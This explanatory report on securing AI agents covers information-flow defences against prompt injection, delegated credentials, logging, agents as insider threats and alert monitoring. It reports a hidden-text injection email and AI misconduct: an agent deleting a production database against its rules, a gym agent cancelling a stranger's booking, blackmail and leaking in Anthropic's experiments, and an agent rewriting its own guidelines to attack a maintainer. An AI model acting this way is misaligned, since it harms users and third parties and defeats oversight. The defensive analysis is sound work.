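According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test while performing the ordinary tasks comparably well. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Ma and colleagues also found a loss of usefulness in the tests described earlier.

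A likely explanation is that separating the two models reduces usefulness only a little, while enforcing the policies reduces it a lot. Paying a bill using details in a file is an ordinary banking task, but a strict policy blocks the payment unless a person approves it, because the account number comes from an untrusted source. Figures for protection and usefulness are therefore comparable only if they come from the same settings.

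Running two models also takes time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the quarantined model can take more than ten seconds to review ten emails, based on GPT-4's response time of one to two seconds. Newer models will differ. In internal tests, reusing plans known to be safe and reading structured data with ordinary parsers instead of a model cut delay and token use by up to half.

People will still have to write security policies even if models get faster. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and that people who get too many approval requests may start accepting everything. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen that does not rely on adding more AI, but he is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about security policies. He finds this hard himself after two decades in application security.

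### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which each piece of data carries a label and anything derived from it inherits that label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them.

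This applies the operation from the privilege-drop formula to the readers of data instead of the rights of an agent, which closes the gap that the formula left. When the repository agent has read a private file and then tries to comment on a public issue, the call fails because only the company's employees are permitted to read the comment, and posting it would let everyone read it.

Costa and colleagues give two example policies that FIDES can check before a tool call. The first allows a consequential call only if its inputs are trusted, and the second allows a call that sends information only if all the recipients are allowed to read it. If a company enforced only the second policy, its agents would still follow injected instructions, but the instructions could not make them send data to anyone who wasn't allowed to read it.

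In a basic agent, one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and every consequential call after that fails. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted or secret results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can then, for example, forward three emails to a colleague without seeing their contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that keeping untrusted data away from the planning model allows more flexible controls.

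Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a message contains. The planner can then query an isolated model that is restricted to certain kinds of answer, such as yes or no. A policy may allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because it carries only one bit of information. A stranger could lie about whether issue 212 describes a crash, and the repository agent might then give the issue the wrong priority, but a single bit can't hold an instruction to publish a password file.

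With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced usefulness by 6.3%. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that hiding data selectively can recover some of the usefulness lost to strict policies.

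Costa and colleagues discuss a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner has to read the list to know which tools to use, and after that its context is only as trustworthy as the list. A request to "handle new issues" raises the same problem. To automate such work safely, a company has to narrow the job, for example by having the agent label issues and suggest fixes while a maintainer chooses which ones it pursues.

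Labels are also easy to get wrong. FIDES tracks data that moves directly, but somebody watching which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secrets that influenced its choices. Garby and colleagues argue that flow tracking tends to fail at the boundary between the part of a system that carries labels and the software around it, and they describe such leaks in CaMeL. They propose LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A programmer can treat untrusted data as trusted only by saying so explicitly in the code, where a reviewer can find it. The researchers used a proof checker to verify security guarantees for any program written in the language, including agents that generate and run their own code.

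On the AgentDojo banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in LLMbda succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, even though its own enforcement was always on. This is a better tradeoff between security and usefulness than CaMeL's on the same tasks, but banking is only one part of AgentDojo, and editing code requires much more free text than making payments.

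Other work lets companies enforce more kinds of rules. CaMeL has no general language for rules about a whole run, so *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A company might require that a maintainer eventually reviews each branch the agent opens, which no check on a single tool call can guarantee. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information-flow control to privacy leaks.

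Programmable privileges are simpler. Progent, one of the systems Ma and colleagues tested, checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which arguments, so it doesn't have to track where every value came from. For the repository agent, a rule might allow writing only to branches whose names begin with "fix-". Such a rule limits where an injected change can go but not what it contains. Adding it to an existing agent is far easier than rebuilding the agent around labels.

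### What each design pattern gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and describe six patterns for doing so. Each is meant to stop untrusted input from triggering a consequential action once the agent has read it.

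| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | The agent cannot change its plan, and an injection can still alter what a call contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Details that do not fit the answer format |
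| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planner handles the results by name only | The planner cannot use the content to decide what to do |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | The same flexibility as plan-then-execute, though the program can express more complex plans |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot take account of the user's exact words |

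The choice depends on which of these losses the job can tolerate. A customer service bot can manage with a menu of actions, and a program that finds invoices needs only a yes or no about each file. The patterns suit software development badly because programmers rely on text that other people wrote. For a coding agent, the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider has a quarantined model convert outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters. The conversion would probably remove any injection, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers read documentation for.

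The repository agent could read issues through a similar form, with fields for the affected component, the version and the type of error. Those fields would be enough to sort issues and reproduce some simpler bugs, but the form would leave out the reporter's account of what went wrong, which is often the most useful part.

### Tokens that carry the requester's rights

Every company that runs agents has to give them credentials. The quickest way is to create a long-lived key and leave it in a configuration file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, explains that a static API key doesn't prove who is using it and typically gives access to everything a service offers. People also leave keys in files and logs where others can find them.

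The alternative is delegated access, in which an authorisation server issues a token when a maintainer starts a task, letting this agent act for this maintainer. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, already does the same for apps that connect to a user's calendar or email. The token should grant only the rights the task needs, such as reading the public repository and writing to one branch, and none that the maintainer lacks. It should expire soon after the task ends. A newer protocol called DPoP ties a token to a cryptographic key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. If the agent passes work to another agent, it should pass on fewer rights than it has, and a specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry that limit along the chain.

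Under the formula, a delegated token gives the agent only the rights that both it and the maintainer have. It doesn't account for the rights of a stranger who opens an issue, because the stranger doesn't start the agent's task and no token carries their rights to the systems the agent calls. If the maintainer may read private code and the token covers it, the agent can use the token to follow an injected instruction as easily as a legitimate one.

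The timing of authorisation matters. A server that authorises the agent at start-up decides before the agent has read anything from outside that might be a reason to refuse. If the company authorises each call separately, it can take account of what the agent has read since. For example, a policy service could refuse to release private code to any session that has opened a public issue. NIST points to AuthZEN, a standard way for programs to request such decisions from an outside policy service. The scaffolding should tell the service what is in the agent's context, because a model that has followed injected instructions may also misreport what it read.

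Narrow tokens help only if the agent cannot reach broader ones. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still come across forgotten credentials while looking for another way to reach its goal. For example, restricting a token to one branch does little to limit the damage if the company leaves an administrator's key on the same machine.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, whether policies can change as the agent's context changes, and what can limit the harm after a prompt injection succeeds. They propose work on tracking the origin of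 prompts and input data to inform decisions about what an agent may do. This would supply information that an ordinary delegated token lacks about any stranger whose text reached the agent. Software development and deployment is among the possible use cases.

Ryan Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the concept paper, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it received more than 600 formal responses. The project was still at an early stage in November 2026. Its web page, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it accepts further comments on a rolling basis. It has not yet published a project description or the promised practice guide, so companies deploying agents now have to assemble the existing standards themselves.

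### Recording which text led to which call

Access logs normally record which account made a request. When the agent is a confused deputy, that account is always its own, so investigators also need to know whose text led it to make the request.

A basic agent cannot identify exactly which inputs led to a call, since anything in its context may have influenced it. Its log can at least list everything the agent had read by then, with the author of each item. A system like CaMeL or FIDES tracks the sources of individual values, so it can record much more detail. For issue 212, the entry might read "write to public branch, refused, patch derived from a stranger's issue and a private password file."

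David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool and API calls. Such a log will contain private code and any passwords the agent read, so it also needs protection.

He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Strict policies also block many calls when there is no attack, so a simple count of failures would give the security team too many false alarms. Grouping the failures by source makes them more useful. If the refused calls come from forty issues by forty people, the policy is probably too strict. If they come from six issues that one new account opened in an hour, somebody may be testing the defences. However, an attacker who has practised on a private copy of the agent may not cause any failures.

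Neither kind of record would have flagged the agent that deleted a failing test before a release, since no outside text was involved.

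## When is an AI agent an insider threat?

The repository agent that deletes a failing test has permission for everything it does. An employee with a valid account can likewise do damage that no firewall will stop, because firewalls keep outsiders out. Many organisations run insider threat programmes for this reason, though they designed them for human employees.

### What makes someone an insider

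The US National Insider Threat Task Force defines an insider threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that this and similar official definitions do not require intent. Careless people count as insider threats, and so do people who believe they are doing the right thing.

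The usual American reference for organisations outside national security is the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out a programme in four steps: define the threat, detect and identify it, assess it, and manage it. CISA first issued the guide in 2020 and published a revision on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The revised guide covers insider threats that involve malice, negligence or unintentional actions, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

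Practitioners often divide the cases slightly differently. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust splits them into malicious, negligent and compromised cases. In the last, an outsider has stolen the insider's credentials or manipulated the insider into helping. This division suits agents better because it separates an agent's own mistakes from an attacker's actions.

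Most insider incidents are not malicious. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* cites a Ponemon report that attributed 53% of them to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users, and 27% to malice. No comparable breakdown exists for agents. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 65% of enterprises had suffered at least one harmful incident involving an agent, but that figure does not separate mistakes from attacks.

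CISA's revision covers AI only where someone uses it to manipulate or deceive employees. SecureWorld points out that this leaves out the risk from AI systems themselves. Most of the government rules that Pistillo and colleagues reviewed have a similar gap because they describe an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". Anyone applying the three categories to agents therefore has to work out the equivalent of each one.

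| Type of insider | Human example | Agent counterpart | What the repository agent might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | An engineer sells source code to a competitor | An agent pursues a goal its operator did not set | Add a hidden account so that it keeps its access |
| Negligent | A clerk emails a customer list to the wrong address | An agent makes a mistake or oversteps its task | Delete a failing test to meet a deadline |
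| Compromised or manipulated | A fraudster talks an employee into a payment | An attacker hijacks an agent | Publish a private file because a stranger's issue told it to |

The malicious employee in the first row is the loosest match for an agent. A malicious employee wants to do harm or doesn't care whether they do, while an agent may cause harm while pursuing a goal that its training or instructions specified badly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "agentic insider threat" and compares the agent to an employee who has absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals. This employee seems loyal, passes audits and does good work until an unfamiliar situation exposes the error.

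The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because its definition requires the agent to behave correctly in every test. Real agents with bad goals may well fail some tests, so the claim is no reason to skip testing.

### The hijacked agent is also a confused deputy

An employee of the engineering group Arup transferred $25 million to an attacker who used deepfake technology to pose as the company's chief financial officer. The employee was a manipulated insider and also a confused deputy, because the attacker had no authority to make the payment.

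An agent that follows a prompt injection is in the same position. At a 2026 security conference, Rob Juncker of Mimecast, an email security company, described one attempt, TechTarget reports. An email contained white text on a white background, in which the sender assured any AI tool reading it that the email was harmless, then asked the tool to collect financial information and intellectual property from the user's inbox and send it to an outside address. An agent that complied would be a hijacked insider, because it would use legitimate access to harm its own company. It would also be a confused deputy, because the sender could not have opened the inbox.

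A team that treats the agent as a confused deputy examines this one request and the authority behind it, while a team that treats it as a compromised insider examines everything the account can reach and everything it has done since the email arrived. The second team must assume that the agent may have read other files, passed instructions to other agents or saved the attacker's text in its memory. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their guidance on agents that a compromised agent can steal data or disable defences while appearing to work normally.

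The confused deputy description is therefore better for designing permissions, and the insider description is better for investigating and containing a successful attack. Some incidents fit only one description. If a thief copies the agent's token and uses it from another computer, the company has a compromised insider account but no confused deputy, because the agent did nothing. When the agent deleted firewall logs for an employee outside the privileged IT group, the agent was a confused deputy and the employee was the malicious insider.

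### A deleted database

The best evidence about agents that overstep comes from ordinary use. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder wrote a detailed account the next day (Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

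The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it ran into credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but all Railway tokens carried full authority, including the power to delete volumes.

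The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the live customer data. When Crane wrote his account, the newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

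According to Crane, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no outside text had misled it. It was a negligent insider, like a contractor who finds a master key in someone else's desk and clears out a storeroom without checking what is inside. The agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but it ran one anyway.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not it matches what led to the action. The commands the agent ran are much better evidence than its explanation.

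Crane blames Cursor and Railway more than the model. He is an angry customer of both, and his own company left the token where the agent could find it, though he says Railway didn't warn how much the token could do. His practical conclusions are still sound. Whatever caused the agent to act, a token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and separate backups would have made it far less serious.

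### A place in a gym class

The second case involved a much smaller loss, and its facts are less certain. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, used an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He ran it on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents, with Claude as the model. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested cancelling the first person's reservation and that the cancellation had worked, so Bird was now third.

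Bird asked the agent to reverse this, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reproduces a message in which the agent explained that the booking system checked a user's identity when they made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but not when they cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the list but not put them back.

Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked to move up. The Next Web, citing Australia's ABC News, puts the cancellation first, while The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) puts it afterwards. The order matters for judging the agent. The security researcher Florian Roth argues that if Bird had already asked to move to the top, and the gym offered no legitimate way to do it, his request invited some kind of workaround. If Bird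 had not yet asked, the agent removed a stranger purely as an experiment.

The evidence comes mainly from Bird and his messages with the agent, and the booking software company would not discuss the details. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeats the ABC's report and adds no independent investigation. The notice treats the case as specification gaming because the agent did what Bird wanted in a way he had not explicitly approved.

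This agent was an insider only from some points of view. The gym had given it no more access than any customer has, so to the gym it was an outsider exploiting a missing permission check. The gym's server was closer to a confused deputy, because it had authority over everyone's bookings and used that authority for a customer who had no right to cancel them. If the agent had been working for a company, that company would have had an insider problem, because its own agent would have broken into someone else's system. It is unclear who would be liable. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told the ABC that software is not a legal person, and that those who might be liable include the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the gym's software provider.

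### Goals the operator did not set

Evidence of agents pursuing their own goals comes mostly from experiments. The best known is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Some did so without any threat of replacement, when the only conflict was between their assigned goal and the company's new direction.

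Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. They gave the models few options between failing and doing harm, put the incriminating details where a model was very likely to notice them, and knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often an office agent will blackmail someone. They aren't an upper limit either, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where the model stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it stated that it was a test.

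Pistillo and colleagues compare behaviour from experiments like these with the harms that insider programmes already cover. Blackmail and unauthorised whistleblowing could count as leaks. Sabotage has the same name in both fields. An agent that copied its own model weights to an outside server could be committing theft. They also list behaviour that would make an insider more dangerous, such as secretly gaining extra permissions or lying to its supervisors. They conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since they accept that behaviour in a contrived test may not carry over to deployment. The comparison does show that a list of harms written for employees needs little change to cover AI agents.

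In a follow-up study, *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Francesca Gomez (2025) tested some of the remedies in the blackmail scenario, using 10 models and 66,600 runs. She drew her measures from research on how stress and opportunity lead employees to harm their employers. The most effective was an escalation channel, which let the agent report its concern to somebody outside the executive's control and guaranteed a pause and an independent review. It cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%, averaged across all models and conditions. Adding an emailed compliance bulletin reduced the rate to 0.85%.

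This is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort. But it comes from a single scenario in which the models had few other ways to object, so an extra option may help less where agents already have several. It also depends on the company keeping its promise to pause and review. Gomez found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used the affair as leverage even when nobody had threatened them and no goals conflicted. The escalation channel stopped this too, but the behavior is hard to explain as a reaction to stress.

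All these models are now old. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse to behave as the gym agent did. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and other results from 2026 are less reassuring. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, according to The Next Web, though the count doesn't distinguish agents with conflicting goals from agents that overstepped in pursuit of the goals they were given. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also acted without authorisation during a test.

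One case outside the laboratory looks more like a conflict of goals. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a new rule requiring a person who could show that they understood each change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece*. The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh and accusing him of discrimination. It later apologised. IEEE Spectrum's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* reports that the agent had edited its own file of behavioural guidelines, adding lines such as "Don't stand down".

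The agent had no privileged access to matplotlib, so it was not an insider there. The case is still a warning to companies that let agents edit their own standing instructions, because an agent could drift from its operator's goals without being retrained or attacked.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Insider programmes rely heavily on what employees care about. Most employees who could steal from their employer don't, partly because they could lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and partly because they feel some loyalty. An agent has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison. The experiments even suggest that threats could backfire, since the prospect of replacement was part of what led to the blackmail. Gomez's escalation channel gives the agent an acceptable way to object, rather than trying to deter it.

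A background check looks at how a person behaved over many years. The nearest equivalent for an agent is testing before deployment, and Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work. Companies can test an agent far more thoroughly than a job applicant by running the same difficult situation thousands of times. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. A supplier's update can also replace a tested model with an untested one that has the same name and credentials.

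Dismissal raises a similar problem. A company can cancel an agent's credentials in minutes, but starting a new agent with the same model and instructions in effect restores the same insider threat.

Copies also weaken organisations' long-standing safeguard of requiring two people to approve a serious action. If two human reviewers each miss one dangerous change in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same change about once in ten thousand. If the reviewers are two copies of one model with the same blind spot, the second may miss almost everything the first missed, which would keep the failure rate close to one in a hundred. An attacker who finds wording that fools one copy can also try it on all the others. However, defenders can fix every copy with a single correction, which is not possible when training staff.

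Talk of motive can also mislead an investigation. People who read that an agent "went rogue" may look for hostility when the cause is a vague instruction or a missing limit. The TechRadar journalist Graham Barlow, quoted in The Next Web on the gym case, thinks agents cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". That is plausible for the gym, where Bird had apparently given the agent no rule against touching other people's bookings. It doesn't fit PocketOS, where the agent broke a rule against destructive commands. A theory about the agent's character would not have helped there either, because the useful repairs were to the token and the backups.

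### Judging what the agent did

Supporters of the insider framing can reply that official definitions never required a motive. Staff running an insider programme can use configuration files and logs to establish what access an agent has and what it did with that access. Rex Booth of SailPoint, an identity security company, told SecureWorld that when a person or an AI agent uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. If investigators often can't establish a human insider's motive, an agent's lack of motive is a weak reason to exclude it.

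This reply works better for definitions than for daily practice. Insider threat programmes for people also look for grievances and erratic behaviour, and coordinate with human resources when somebody leaves on bad terms, but little of this applies to agents. The cause of an incident still matters after the team has contained it. A hijacked agent needs less exposure to untrusted text, a careless one needs tighter limits, and one that keeps pursuing a goal nobody gave it may need a different model. Investigators can look for these causes without deciding whether the agent meant harm.

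Organisations also need to see what an agent does before they can judge its conduct. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency found that 44% of the organisations it surveyed had little or no visibility into what their agents were doing, according to FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*. The article's author works for a company that sells network security, but the figure comes from the government.

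Organisations can manage this threat without creating a new department. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise them to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, but warn that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. David Soto, head of security at Trellix, similarly told IT Brew that organisations should modify existing policies to explain how they apply to agents. Pistillo and colleagues want additional measures for government agencies that handle secrets, including written grounds for withdrawing a model's access and a formal review when it behaves badly. Those measures make sense where a leak could endanger national security, but they would be excessive for an agent that sorts bug reports and cannot reach anything valuable.

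Most companies could start by adding agents to their existing procedures for staff who join, change roles or leave. Juncker described an employee who gave a research agent his own credentials. The agent copied the organisation's entire OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, to an outside cloud account. When the employee later left, nobody disabled his account, and the agent kept running on it. If the leaving checklist had covered agents, someone could have shut this one down on his last day.

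## How are agents monitored and restricted when treated as insiders?

Insider-threat programmes combine limits with monitoring for harm that the limits still allow. Limits such as an offboarding checklist protect a company even when nobody suspects the person leaving. Most of these limits work as well for agents as for people, but monitoring is harder to adapt to agents.

### Separate accounts, split duties and temporary access

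The repository agent needs its own account, not a maintainer's login or a key that several agents share. Investigators can then tell the agent's actions from the maintainer's, and the security team can switch the agent off without locking anyone out. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from the CERT research group at Carnegie Mellon University, advises organisations to change the password of every shared account that a departing employee used. A company whose agents share one key would likewise have to replace it whenever one agent misbehaved, and the others would stop working until they had the new one.

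The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, each with a role, and regularly comparing it with the agents running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The entry for the repository agent could state its job and name the maintainer who is responsible for it. If a developer set up a test copy and forgot about it, systems would refuse the copy because it wouldn't be in the registry.

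Separation of duties means nobody can complete a sensitive process alone. In an accounts department, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. The company could split the repository agent's work between one agent that reads issues but cannot write anything and another that writes patches to a branch. Neither could accept a patch into the main version or start a release. The five countries' guidance suggests approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. The approving agents should use different models, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots.

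Access should also end when the agent no longer needs it. For example, a delegated token can expire once the repository agent finishes issue 212. For high-impact actions, the guidance recommends just-in-time credentials, which the agent receives only when it needs them.

OpenAI applies the same idea to single actions in Codex, its coding agent. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the current session, according to *Running Codex safely*. If a user overrules an automated refusal, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the retry still goes through review, according to the *Auto-review* documentation.

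An agent deleted PocketOS's database with a token that the company had created for a different job, so an expiry date on the token might have prevented the deletion. But expiry doesn't limit what an agent does while its access is valid, and the deletion took nine seconds.

### Permissions and logs out of the agent's reach

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to be unable to change their own privileges. They also want agents to be able to give other agents access only with an expiry date and a record of who granted it.

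A coding agent can break this rule during ordinary work, because its job is to edit files, and many systems keep permissions in files. The company should store the repository agent's settings and the build system's access rules where the agent cannot write. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it. An agent may try this without a bad motive, because a broad role is often the quickest way to get a job working.

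Logs need similar protection. The scaffolding and the code-hosting service should record what the repository agent does and send the records to a system the agent can't write to. The five countries' guidance also advises requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. That requirement would have stopped the patching agent from clearing the firewall logs for a malicious employee.

Independent records also let the company check an agent's own account of its work. If the repository agent reports that every test passed, the build system's log can show that one fewer test ran than the day before. Developers may also trust an agent more when they can see what it does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about what would make them give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked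 for agents with firm limits, visible behaviour or actions that people can undo.

### What is normal for an agent?

Behavioural monitoring starts with a baseline, a record of what an account usually does. Software compares new activity with the baseline and raises an alert when it differs enough. The *Common Sense Guide* recommends separate baselines for the individual, the role, the department and the whole organisation. An accountant who starts downloading source code departs from the individual and role baselines, even if half the company does so every day.

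One of the guide's cases shows why analysts need to connect events. An employee disabled her organisation's antivirus software, installed malware, used it to get into her supervisor's system, and planted a logic bomb (code that does its damage later) on a critical server. Each step should have caused an alert, and together they would have shown that something was badly wrong, but the organisation treated them as isolated events and followed up none of them.

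A baseline for the repository agent might cover how many files it reads per issue, which commands it runs, which sites it contacts and where it writes. The company should also attach a task and an owner to every action, so that an analyst can check whether the action fits the task. This check is more informative than checking whether the action is unusual. Reading a password file might make sense while the agent repairs the login code, but not while it corrects a spelling mistake. If the agent writes to a branch when it has no open task, someone should ask the owner why.

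Insider programmes also draw on disciplinary records, travel reports and company credit card statements, which have no equivalent for agents. But a company can record every message an agent receives and every command it runs, which it could rarely do with its staff. Those records contain employees' words, so the guide's advice to consult a lawyer before monitoring people applies to recording agents too.

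Baselines are harder to build for agents because their normal work varies more. The repository agent might correct one line on Monday and reorganise two hundred files on Tuesday, both at a maintainer's request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently even when given the same prompt. Working hours are a useful signal for people but mean little for software that runs all night. A new version of the model can also change the behaviour of every agent in the company at once, and analysts then have to work out whether an attack or the upgrade caused thousands of departures from the baseline.

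There is also far more activity to monitor. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the AI safety company Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The five countries' agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find.

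These problems are much easier when an agent has a narrow job. Unlike a general coding agent, an agent that only labels issues has a short list of normal actions, so almost anything outside that list deserves an alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", because the people a company monitors are mostly authorised users doing their jobs. The same is true of the agents it monitors.

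Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would catch nine harmful actions a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes each, the day's alerts would take 84 hours to read, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every harmful action would add only one true alert. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine of the 999,990 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate more than a hundred times lower than 0.1%.

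Grouping alerts by session (one run of an agent on one task) can help, depending on how the company does it. Suppose the million actions make up 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, the ten harmful actions are split evenly across five sessions, and the monitor's errors are random.

| What an analyst investigates | Harm caught per day | False cases per day | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
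| Every flagged action | 9 of 10 actions | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Every session with at least one flagged action | Nearly always all 5 sessions | About 950 | 0.5% |
| Every session with at least two flagged actions | About 4 of 5 sessions | About 46 | 8% |

Opening one case per session barely reduces the number of cases here, because random false alarms are spread across about 950 different sessions. Waiting for a second flagged action before opening a case removes most of the false cases, but the company then misses roughly one harmful session in five.

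Real false alarms aren't random, since a legitimate but unusual task, such as replacing all the company's passwords, might set off a dozen at once. Grouping then saves more work because the analyst opens one case instead of twelve, but the two-alert rule filters out fewer false alarms than the table suggests. The rule also responds only after the second flagged action, when the first may already have done damage.

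Blocking some actions outright avoids this trade-off. The repository agent never needs to read the release key, delete a repository or change its own permissions. If six of the ten harmful actions are of these kinds, forbidding them stops all six, including any the monitor would have missed. The monitor then misses about two harmful actions every five days instead of one a day. Yet a smaller share of its alerts are real, because it now finds fewer than four real cases a day among the same thousand false ones. Although that share is a good guide to an analyst's workload, it is therefore a poor measure of the company's safety.

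### How much do AI companies check?

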